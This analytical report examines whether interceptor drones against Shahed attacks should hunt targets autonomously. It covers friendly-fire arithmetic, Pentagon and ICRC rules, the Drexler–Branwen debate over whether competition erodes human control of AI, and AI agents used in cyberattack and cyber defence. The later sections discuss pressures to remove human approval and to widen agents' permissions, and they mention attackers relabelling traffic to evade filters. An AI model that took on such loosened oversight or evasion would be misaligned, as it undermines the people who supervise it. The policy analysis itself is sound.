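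### Where defenders search and where they use cues

Ukraine faces by far the largest drone attacks, yet people cue its main interceptors and assign their targets. It can work this way because it has thousands of microphones, many radars, and centers that combine their data.

The 358 missile is the clearest example of apparent autonomous hunting, but the forces that use it aren't the defenders facing the most attackers. They have poor sensor coverage, and their usual targets are a few surveillance drones.

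Two groups of cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since Iran designed the 358 before any country faced attacks on the scale that Ukraine does. Still, if the number of attackers were the main cause, we would expect Ukraine to be the leading user of searching weapons, and it isn't.

The interceptors waiting off Odesa are a partial exception. Ukraine can put microphones on cell towers across its own territory but not across the Black Sea, and low-flying drones can stay below coastal radar coverage for much of their approach. Long patrols make sense there because of these gaps in detection as well as the number of attackers. If software selects the interceptors' targets, they may already be Ukraine's first autonomous hunters.

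The Gulf states are a useful comparison because the attacks on them were similar in size. Iran launched nearly 2,000 drones in the first week of the 2026 war, while Russia launched over 1,720 at Ukraine in the last week of winter. FPRI notes that videos often showed Shaheds breaking through Gulf defenses, which was relatively rare in Ukraine. Videos are a poor measure of interception rates, and Gulf defenders also faced hundreds of ballistic missiles. But FPRI's explanation that Ukraine had cheaper weapons and much more practice is plausible, and Ukraine was doing better without sending out weapons to choose their own targets.

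### Guns, robots, lasers, microwaves and rockets

Defenders can also counter large attacks with weapons that stay close to what they protect. Gun turrets with automatic aiming are the most established of these. The Ukrainian Sky Sentinel combines a heavy machine gun with sensors and software that detects and tracks drones. Each turret costs about $150,000, and its gun can hit aircraft up to 1,500 m away, according to Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel*.

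The developers think 10 to 30 turrets can protect a city. Each turret has a range of 1.5 km, so 30 turrets cover at most 212 km², a quarter of the 850 km² city in the earlier example. That many could protect power stations and other important sites, but not every street. A jet flying at 400 km/h travels from the edge of a turret's range to the turret in 13.5 seconds.

Sources disagree about how much the Sky Sentinel does on its own. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes it as engaging targets autonomously, while ITC.ua reports that a person must authorize it to fire. Perhaps "autonomously" refers only to aiming. The U.S. Army paper also lists short range and bad weather as limits.

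Use of these turrets is growing. In August 2026 a battalion in the Sumy region received five Sky Sentinels, and one was already on combat duty, according to UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. More than ten units were using another AI turret by May, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones*. These reports are good evidence that units want turrets, but they don't include hit rates.

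Turrets can also be mobile. Katola (2026) reports in *Ground robot joins Ukraine’s hunt for Russia’s jet Shaheds* that Ukraine's 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade said an armed ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November. One claimed kill is too little evidence to judge the approach, but a robot can defend an exposed position without putting a gun crew there.

Lasers reached combat the same month. Militarnyi's *Private Air Defense Shoots Down Jet-Powered Geran Drone Using Ukrainian Laser* (2026) reports that a private air defense team used one to bring down a jet-powered drone. The developers of the Blysk, a 4 kW laser on duty in Kyiv, say it burns through a small drone in a fraction of a second but needs several seconds for a Shahed. A shot reportedly costs less than a machine gun cartridge, and the laser doesn't depend on a stock of expensive ammunition.

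A laser can still engage only one drone at a time. If it had a range of 2 km, needed four seconds to burn through a Shahed and took two more to aim at the next, it could stop three jet-powered Shaheds flying side by side at 400 km/h before the rest arrived. Cloud and fog would reduce that number. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that Brave1 still regards laser air defense as experimental and that a presidential adviser said it was too soon to discuss mass production.

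Microwaves are the most direct answer to saturation because they are the only one of these weapons that can disable many drones with a single burst. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the most promising technology against swarms, but only as a last layer of defense, because their range is very short. China may also shield some of its drones against them. The U.S. Army and Air Force had deployed two microwave systems by September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), but deployment is weak evidence of performance. Pettyjohn and Campbell also warn that American tests of electromagnetic weapons have been unrealistic.

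Cheap guided rockets, like those the MQ-9 has fired, are more proven, but their main problem is supply. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that in June 2025 the United States diverted rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

| Weapon | How it helps against large attacks | Main limit | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun turret | Aims faster than a gun crew and uses cheap ammunition | Reaches about 1.5 km | More than ten units use one model, but no public hit rate |
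| Armed ground robot | Puts a gun where a crew would be exposed | One gun, with short range | One claimed jet kill |
| Laser | Costs very little per shot | One drone at a time, and poor in cloud | First jet kill, still experimental |
| Microwave weapon | Can disable many drones at once | Very short range | Deployed by the U.S., with little public evidence from combat |
| Guided rocket | Much cheaper than a traditional missile | Limited supply, one target per rocket | Combat use by the U.S. |

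None of these weapons has to search a wide area to be useful. Their range is short, so a defender needs many of them, and they are unlikely to replace interceptor drones across a whole country. But they can stop drones that get past the interceptors, so each interceptor crew has fewer to stop.

### Which pressures favor independent search?

The pressures on defenders call for different kinds of autonomy, and most have remedies that leave target selection to a person.

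| Pressure | What it mainly favors | Alternatives to autonomous hunting |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers | Automated flight and target assignment | Shared crews, orders for whole groups, short-range weapons |
| Too few pilots | Automated flight | Remote control from a shared pool of pilots |
| Faster targets | Early launch, loitering and automatic terminal guidance | Faster interceptors and earlier cues |
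| Jamming | Navigation and guidance without a link | Selecting the target before launch |
| Gaps in radar coverage | Independent search | More radars, microphones or airborne sensors |
| Fear of revealing a radar | Independent search | Passive sensors |

Autonomous hunting is most attractive when a defender has neither a cue to the target's location nor a dependable link to the interceptor. The interceptor then has to search for targets and choose among them without an operator. If only one is missing, an operator can still choose the target, either by watching the interceptor's video over the link or by using the cue before launch.

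Larger attacks can still push a defender toward autonomous hunting indirectly, either by destroying the radars that supply cues or by presenting so many targets that even an interceptor patrolling without cues often finds one. The pressure on Ukraine would be greatest if Russia combined large numbers of attackers with successful attacks on Ukraine's sensor network.

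## What mistakes can a searching defender make, and which rules limit it?

Autonomous hunting is attractive when an interceptor has no cue or no link to an operator, but these conditions also remove the usual checks on it. Nobody can compare its target with a radar track without a cue, or call off the attack without a link. Even an interceptor with both can meet more friendly aircraft and fly over more homes than a gun's rounds do.

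### Friendly drones that look hostile

If friendly drones flew at the same density everywhere, a Sting would have about 70 times as many within reach as the gun beside the power station. The density is probably higher than average near a Shahed, because other interceptors are chasing it too. When two crews send interceptors after the same Shahed from behind, the second interceptor's camera may pick up the first.

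How often software attacks the wrong aircraft depends on what else is flying as well as on how good the software is. Suppose it recognizes 99% of Shaheds and mistakes 1% of all other aircraft for Shaheds:

| Search area | Shaheds | Other aircraft | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Shahed route at night | 90 | 10 | 89.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
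| Near the front | 10 | 990 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an accuracy figure from one place is a poor guide to accuracy in another. If a crew moved an interceptor from the Shahed route to the front without changing its software, half of its attacks could go wrong.

A better camera won't always stop an interceptor from mistaking a friendly drone for a hostile one, because the two can match the same stored description. Both sides fly the same commercial models near the front, and the American LUCAS attack drone is modeled on the Shahed.

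In a well-documented case on 4 May 2023, Ukraine deliberately shot down one of its own drones, a Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 that had lost control over the Kyiv region. Ukraine's Air Force said an uncontrolled drone over the capital could do damage. Accidental losses are harder to count because when a small drone's video cuts out, its pilot may not know whether a friendly gunner, a jammer or a dead battery was responsible.

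### The laser shootdown near El Paso

On 26 February 2026, the US military shot down a drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 80 km southeast of El Paso. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin, *Our heads are exploding*, 2026).

The Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace, confirmed the shootdown in a joint statement that called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace. The evidence about who owned it comes from three senior Democrats on House committees, who spoke after officials notified them. They are political opponents of the administration, but they were in a position to know, and the word "seemingly" is consistent with their account.

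It was the second laser incident in the area in two weeks. In the first, CBP fired at what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. The FAA closed the airspace around El Paso for a planned ten days but reopened it within hours (Michigan Public, 2026). The target was reportedly a shiny party balloon (TWZ, *Airspace closure over laser weapon use a glaring example*). Funk and Toropin report that the laser hit nothing, which fits the balloon account only if they mean it hit no drone.

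Poor coordination most likely caused the February shootdown, though the joint statement didn't explain the mistake. People familiar with the first incident said CBP had used the laser without coordinating with the FAA. The lawmakers complained that the administration had sidestepped a bill to train operators and improve communication between the agencies. The reports contain no evidence that software chose either target. A person with a short-range weapon can evidently make the same mistake as a searching interceptor if nobody tells them which friendly aircraft are in the air.

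Small error rates would also add up quickly at the border. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 m of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or about 147 a day. If defenders wrongly attacked one in every thousand, they would make about one mistake a week.

The military has kept using lasers at the U.S.-Mexico border. One brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and officials reported a 75% drop in drones probing the border, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Those figures are evidence that the laser can hit drones, but they don't include an error rate.

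### Crewed aircraft

Mistakes are far more serious when the aircraft has people in it. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

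Both cases show that identification can fail even for large aircraft that their own side is expecting. These defenders had much better radar and identification equipment than a $3,500 interceptor carries. People took part in both decisions, so neither case is evidence that software is worse than a human crew.

In Ukraine, searching interceptors may fly especially close to crewed aircraft, because helicopters and F-16s hunt the same drones. A heat seeker that reacts to any hot engine would be a poor choice there. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since February 2022, so its interceptors are unlikely to meet an airliner. That risk is greater near El Paso, where civilian aircraft still fly.

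### Debris and live warheads

A destroyed drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, it travels this far from the point of interception:

d = v × √(2h/g)

Here v is the drone's speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A Shahed flying at 185 km/h lands about 1 km farther on if hit at 2,000 m, and about 230 m farther on if hit at 100 m. Air resistance shortens the distance, but a drone that still has its wings may glide much farther.

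Interceptors that miss are also a hazard. Syrskyi's figures for February 2026 imply about 4,800 flights without a kill. Some interceptors return and others carry no explosives, but if 2% of those flights had ended with a live charge on the ground, Ukraine would have had 96 more unexploded warheads to find that month.

Intercepting drones away from the defended site can also reduce the danger from falling wreckage. A gun beside a power station brings drones down near the station, whereas an interceptor can attack them over fields 20 km away. Some Ukrainian crews already wait until Shaheds have passed populated areas before attacking them. An interceptor that hunts autonomously would need a map of where it may attack, an estimate of where the wreckage will fall, and a reliable enough estimate of its own position to use both.

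### The second attack and the lost link

An interceptor that attacks again by itself, as Yartura's Dancer does, can end up over different ground as well as chasing a different drone. The Dancer needs 27 seconds to fly a full circle at top speed, and in that time a jet-powered Shahed flying at 400 km/h covers 3 km. An attack that the operator approved over a field may therefore take place over a village.

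An operator can cancel an attack only while the link works. Suppose the operator would want to cancel 1% of attacks, and the link fails during 10% of all attacks. If the two are unrelated, one attack in a thousand goes ahead against the operator's wishes, or about six in a month with 6,300 flights. The real number could be higher, because jamming is heaviest near the front, where friendly drones are also most common.

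An interceptor that loses its link could continue its attack only if a person has already approved that particular object and the seeker has kept it in view. This is a compromise between always continuing and always breaking off.

The Dutch flight tests suggest how strict the second condition should be. In one flight, the interceptor mistakenly chased a bird or another aircraft and kept going after losing sight of it for 3.7 seconds. In a successful attempt, it lost sight of its target for less time. A time limit between the two would have ended the mistaken chase without interrupting the successful one, but two flights are too few to set the limit.

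### Keeping an interceptor within its limits

Military aircraft identify one another with a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the aircraft may be civilian. If 98% of friendly aircraft replied correctly and 50 flew each night, an average of one per night would fail to do so.

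Transponders also add cost and weight to an interceptor meant to be cheap, and their signals can reveal it to the enemy. Russian reconnaissance drones already detect interceptors by their video transmissions. A control center can instead track every interceptor it launches and tell each one to ignore anything at the others' positions. But a hunter that has lost its link would have only old positions, and a friendly interceptor flying at 300 km/h moves 5 km in a minute.

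Reserved airspace works without any signal. Commanders assign a block of sky to one kind of weapon for a set time and keep everyone else out. This is probably the best protection against friendly fire for a hunter without a link, because it doesn't depend on the software recognizing anything. But other defenses can't use the block. A jet-powered Shahed crosses a 1,000 km² square in less than five minutes, and an F-16 chasing it would have to turn away at the edge of the block.

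The hunter also has to stay inside its block. A geofence, a boundary stored in the interceptor's software, is only as reliable as the interceptor's position estimate. Suppose jamming blocks GPS and the remaining navigation drifts by 5% of the distance flown. After 70 minutes at 100 km/h, the interceptor could be almost 6 km from its estimated position. To keep it inside a circle with a 20 km radius, the crew would have to program a radius of about 14 km, which gives up about half of the area. Matching the camera image to a map can reduce the drift over land, but it helps little over water.

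A self-destruct timer can still stop an interceptor when everything else fails, because it works without a link or GPS. On its own, though, it limits distance only loosely, since an interceptor flying at 225 km/h can cover 37.5 km in ten minutes. The pieces also fall on whatever is below. The Latvian Blaze can return to base instead, which is safer over a town if its navigation still works.

### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

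U.S. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they carry out "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2012 version applied the exemption to "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms", meaning crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft.

The 2023 version made the list longer:

| Weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version |
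|---|---|---|
| Supervised, defending staffed sites or crewed vehicles | Exempt if it doesn't select people as targets | Exempt against equipment, including when a network connects the site to a weapon elsewhere |
| Supervised, defending deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels | Not on the list | Exempt against equipment |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |
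| Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Exempt |

Whether a roaming interceptor qualifies for the exemption depends mostly on the word "local". An interceptor that circles 5 km from an air base, supervised by an operator, while dozens of drones approach would probably qualify. A missile like the 358, sent 150 km away to wait for a surveillance drone, would not, because it defends no particular site and a single slow Reaper is not a saturation attack. The patrols off Odesa fall in between, since they protect a city from saturation attacks but may do so far out at sea. The exemption also requires operator supervision, which the weapon loses if its link fails.

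The other rows are less restrictive. An interceptor that escorts a patrolling drone would roam with it and could still be exempt under the 2023 list. A version of the Coyote Block 3NK that selected its own targets might also be exempt if it disables drones without physical force, because that exemption doesn't require local defense.

Officials can approve a weapon that falls outside the directive's exemptions, and exempt weapons must still meet its design requirements. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. The 2023 version applies the same requirement to geographic area, which is directly relevant to an interceptor that chases a Shahed out of its search area. The review that the White House ordered in mid-2026 could change any of these rules.

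### The Red Cross's proposed limits

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and on the number of attacks. It also proposed limiting the situations in which they are used, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects.

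In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed treaty language that would prohibit weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and limit the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. It complained that the draft governments were considering contained neither rule, although earlier drafts had included the restriction on targets.

An interceptor that hunts only Shaheds satisfies the ICRC's proposed target rules fairly easily. The rules offer less protection to the crew of a military helicopter, because the helicopter is also military by nature and the aircraft, rather than a person, triggers the weapon. The ICRC's examples of acceptable targets include tanks and warships, which carry crews. Under its proposals, a side's own helicopters would therefore depend for protection on limits on where and in what situations the interceptor may operate,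 and on the defender's identification system.

The limit on situations is the hardest one for a searching interceptor to meet. A crew can inspect a power station and its surroundings before switching on a gun, but it can't inspect 1,000 km² that way, and the area may change during a long patrol. Users of autonomous weapons will probably not know what the weapons will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That description fits a loitering interceptor much better than a gun that fires only at what flies toward it.

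The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons said in its 2023 report that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft added a defined perimeter and a safeguard against weapons significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention. An interceptor whose software widened its search area to follow a fast jet would conflict with both additions.

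### Does a drone that attacks drones count as lethal?

The definition the expert group adopted in September 2026 covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". On a quick reading, this seems to exclude an interceptor built to destroy unmanned aircraft.

The group's chair read the definition more broadly. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. An interceptor with an explosive warhead can kill a helicopter crew, so it would probably count if it selected its own targets. It is less clear whether a drone that fires a net would count.

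The chair added that the definition still covers a system if people choose only a class of targets for it, which matches the American rule.

Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Read literally, the new wording could include sensors that only might contribute to an attack, and they might then need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. In Ukraine, that could mean thousands of microphones on cell towers. Sari doubts that governments clearly intended this, and the chair said the new wording has essentially the same meaning as the old.

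### What governments agreed in November 2026

The definition and the rest of the expert group's text went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the delegates could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group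 Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the convention works by consensus, so a large majority wasn't enough. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

The positions had been clear since September. Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey had accepted the text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use and doesn't rule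 out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorized.

Turkey's reading would allow a hunting interceptor with a preset area and time. For now, the limits on such a weapon come from the existing laws of war and each country's policy. Ukraine's policy, which bans fully autonomous operation, is stricter than the American one.

### Should the rules be looser when the target is unmanned?

A Shahed has nobody on board, and one that gets through may kill people on the ground. Hesitation therefore carries a risk that it doesn't carry when the target is a person. Hrytseniuk's argument for keeping people on the loop rests on this difference, as does the American exemption for supervised weapons that attack only equipment. Speaking about autonomous weapons in general, Russia told the September meeting that they could reduce harm.

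A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Let p be the chance that a detected object is friendly or civilian, C the harm from hitting it by mistake, and H the harm from letting a Shahed through. Attacking is the better choice if:

p < H / (H + C)

The same interceptor, running the same software, can need very different thresholds for attacking on the same night. If the worst possible mistake is to lose a cheap interceptor, that might be a hundredth as bad as missing a Shahed, and the defender should attack unless it is 99% sure that the object is friendly. But if the object could be a crewed helicopter and the defender regards that mistake as 100 times as bad as missing a Shahed, it should attack only when the probability that the object is friendly is below about 1%.

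The rules can reasonably be looser where no crewed aircraft can be present, which reserved airspace can largely ensure. Limiting the weapon's stored target description to drones isn't enough to justify looser rules, because the software can still attack a crewed aircraft by mistake.

Reserving airspace doesn't remove the people below it, however. A city of 850 km² with three million residents has about 3,500 people per square kilometer. In countryside with 50 per square kilometer, a falling wreck is about 70 times less likely to land on someone. The sea off Odesa is emptier still, so it is one of the better places for a searching interceptor. But cargo ships use those waters, and the crew that launches a patrol in the evening may not know which ships will be under it by midnight.

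## What does this case show about keeping defensive AI bounded?

Writers on AI safety were arguing about bounded systems years before anyone used an interceptor drone against a Shahed. They disagree about whether people can keep very capable AI limited to narrow tasks or whether competition pushes them to let it act more freely.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes supplying advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited job. He thinks this could provide the benefits of advanced AI without a single AI that has broad goals, although some services could be agents, meaning systems that act by themselves. A translation service, for example, could have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still do nothing except translate text. Developers could test each finished service extensively before putting it to use.

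The essayist Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and lets them act on it, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Branwen expects people who use agents to outcompete those who use tools, so a world that relies on tools would be unstable.

### What each predicts about defenders under pressure

Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed can be critical in guiding a missile or launching a defensive one, and he expects competition to lead people to hand such decisions to software. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. Software that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer people excellent options, and people can approve in advance a plan that includes very fast responses. Drexler therefore sees little reason for leaders to give up authority over strategy.

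He also describes how AI could strengthen defense. AI systems would play attacker and defender against each other to find weaknesses before a threat appeared. Defenders would then deploy security services with far more resources than any attacker had, and keep watching for new threats.

Branwen's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share p of the time a process takes, removing that person makes the process faster by a factor of:

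1 / (1 − p)

If a person causes half the delay in an automated trading system, removing the person doubles the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person's share of the delay grows. When that share reaches 99%, removing the person makes the system 100 times as fast.

Branwen also expects human checks to weaken with time. In advanced chess, people play with computer help, and grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen saw a similar risk in American drone operations, where the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots and the remaining human control was becoming a formality.

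Agents may also be better at finding things out because they can choose what to examine next, which is an advantage in a search. Branwen concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of someone hacking a whole drone fleet may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

### Interceptor drones as a test

Both writers would have predicted that software would take over most of the flying, so the MaXon interceptor's automatic flight doesn't favor either view. Software that selected targets wouldn't settle their disagreement either, because whether to attack a particular Shahed is a tactical decision, and Drexler expects competition to automate such decisions. Ukraine's rule that a person must verify the target is stricter than his argument requires.

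Drexler's argument would be weaker if software began to decide which cities to protect, where interceptors may fly or when to widen a search area. Nothing public suggests that it does. Automatic target assignment, which Ukraine's planned nationwide air defense system may include, could come close. But if commanders set the priorities beforehand, automatic assignment would be the kind of fast response under a human plan that Drexler describes.

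The trend fits Branwen's argument better. Ukrainian companies have automated interception step by step, and the Pentagon loosened its rules on supervised weapons between 2012 and 2023. Ukraine's shortage of pilots also resembles the one Branwen described in the US Air Force.

The argument from speed is weak for interceptors because most of the delay is flight time. A MaXon interceptor takes about 320 seconds to fly 20 km. If the operator needs ten seconds to choose the target, p, the operator's share of the delay, is about 0.03, and removing the operator makes the interception only 3% faster. At 600 km/h the same flight takes 120 seconds, and the gain is only about 8%. The operator's share rises when many drones wait for one person's attention, but by the earlier crew calculations this becomes serious only in very large and concentrated attacks.

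The most autonomous interceptors have not outperformed the others in combat so far. Pilots flew nearly all of the interceptions that made these weapons important. Branwen makes an exception for agents that are "considerably worse" than tools, and an interceptor without a cue is considerably worse at finding a Shahed than one with a cue. Even the 358 missile's users probably chose it because they lacked reliable radar, not because it outperformed weapons with human operators.

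This case fits Drexler's account of strong defense less well than his account of who makes decisions. He assumes that defenders can prepare without opposition and with ample resources. Ukraine had to build its interceptor force during a war, and Russia's switch to jet-powered drones made many of Ukraine's cheap interceptors too slow within months.

### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Computer networks allow a closer comparison, because attackers and defenders both already use AI systems. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Many attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through the stages of a break-in. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network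 security. It came out in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). It was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

American agencies describe the same trend. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the agency that protects US civilian government networks, reports "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and in critical infrastructure. The FBI warned on 5 December of campaigns under way in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

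The size of the increase is unclear. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws companies were finding, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC's later statement may be based on break-ins that victims took weeks to discover.

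The agencies agree more closely on what has changed. CISA says the frameworks exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more organizations. In this respect, the rise looks more like Russia's growing number of propeller drones than its switch to jets.

That may not last. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers with models like these could find weaknesses that defenders don't know about.

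ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. No rule requires criminals to keep people involved, so this is some evidence that competition doesn't remove people from every step. It is also easy to explain in Branwen's terms, because choosing a victim takes very little of an attacker's time.

### What defensive software does without approval

The simplest network defense is a filter at the boundary, such as a firewall, which blocks traffic that matches written rules. By the standard used for weapons, a firewall selects its own targets, because people supply only the rules. Few people object, because it acts at one boundary and a wrong block is usually easy to undo.

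Rules can become outdated, just as a radar cue can. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI listed 102 internet addresses tied to attacks in its December notice but warned that cloud companies reassign addresses. An organization that blocks an old address without checking it may cut off a harmless customer.

Automatic containment acts inside the network. The FBI wants organizations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate systems immediately, and to have staff review the response afterwards. It also wants a person to approve payments, which can be hard to reverse. CISA is more cautious and recommends that organizations name people authorized to carry out containment steps the organization has approved and tested in advance.

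Branwen's argument from speed is much stronger here because there is no flight time. Suppose software can revoke a stolen password in one second but an analyst needs five minutes to approve it. Removing the approval makes the response about 300 times as fast. The delay matters because, according to the FBI, AI-driven attacks chain small configuration errors together until they gain administrator control, and attackers may create several accounts within seconds.

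Some defensive agents search for intruders. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, describe one that runs continuously for tens of thousands of customers of Microsoft's Defender security software. It investigates security incidents, looks for gaps in the account of what the attacker did, and issues an alert with an explanation when it finds hidden malicious activity.

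During a 120-day evaluation, the agent produced new alerts for about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and 80.1% of those alerts were correct, according to customer feedback. At those rates, about 150 of every 1,000 incidents would have new alerts, and about 30 of those alerts would be wrong. Analysts would spend some time checking the false alerts, but if the agent could also disconnect a computer each time it raised an alert, it would interrupt 30 people's work or shut down 30 servers for no reason.

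Customers may not notice every mistake the agent makes, and their feedback can't show how many intruders it missed. A separate offline test provides some evidence about those misses. The agent scored 0.78 and the baseline 0.52 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of real threats found. If the agent's precision in that test was also about 80%, it found roughly three-quarters of the hidden activity.

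The offline test used GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, so the agent's narrow role comes from what Microsoft allows it to read and do. This fits Drexler's view that a system can have broad knowledge and a limited task. A customer or developer could therefore widen the task by changing permissions, much as a crew could widen the task of a circling interceptor.

| Limit | Filter at the boundary | Automatic containment | Microsoft's searching agent |
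|---|---|---|---|
| Where it may act | One boundary | The accounts and systems its owner includes | Incidents in Microsoft Defender |
| For how long | While switched on | While switched on | Continuously |
| Kinds of target | Traffic that matches a rule | Stolen credentials and compromised systems | Hidden malicious activity |
| Who selects the target | The software, using a written rule | The software, under a plan people approved | The software chooses what to report |
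| Act again or choose another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undoing a mistake | Change the rule | Reissue the credential or reconnect the system | Dismiss the alert |

All three choose their own targets and have no set end time. They are limited mainly in where they may act and what they may do. So a defensive system can be bounded even if nobody approves each target, as long as its mistakes are small and people can reverse them.

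Agents that can take stronger action are harder to limit. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), researchers have not yet solved the problem of combining adaptive detection with formal safety constraints so that agents can act without exceeding acceptable risk. One system the survey covers, Argos, avoids part of this problem by using a language model to write detection rules that people can read and audit, but it does little beyond detection and explanation.

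Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, has said defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can fail at 99 companies and still succeed at the next one, but a mistake by a defender's agent can disrupt the company it has to keep running.

### Does better detection keep these defenders bounded?

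Good detection helps network defenders much as a cue helps an interceptor. If a log shows that one account is copying thousands of files, software can suspend that account and leave the rest of the network alone. Microsoft's agent also starts from a cue, because it investigates incidents rather than searching everything a customer owns.

The current attacks give defenders plenty of cues. Users of the frameworks "trade stealth for speed" (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*), and CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity and copying logs to a separate, protected system. An intruder who disables security tools is attacking the defender's sensors, like a drone that destroys a radar.

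Some cues are easy to fake. Constantin reports that the label an attacking program sends to a server sometimes contains the word "artex", but attackers can change the label to "authorized" or "security-scan". A filter that relied on such labels would have the same weakness as an air defense system that accepted a forged friendly signal.

The frameworks described so far are fast but noisy, and the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter. A slow intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee, with no burst of traffic to show where to search, so defenders would have more reason to let agents look through the whole network. They could still limit those agents to raising alerts, as Microsoft's does, but a quick intruder might finish before anyone read them. The pressure to let agents both search and act is therefore greatest when an attack is both hard to detect and fast.

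Defenders can also give attackers less to exploit, which requires no agent. The NCSC says established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. AI is also helping. According to Martin, the NCSC's chief executive said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Finding and fixing flaws before an attack is close to the preparation Drexler proposed, and a person can review each fix before it goes into use. But a fix protects only the organizations that install it, and an attacker's agent can find a forgotten password in minutes.

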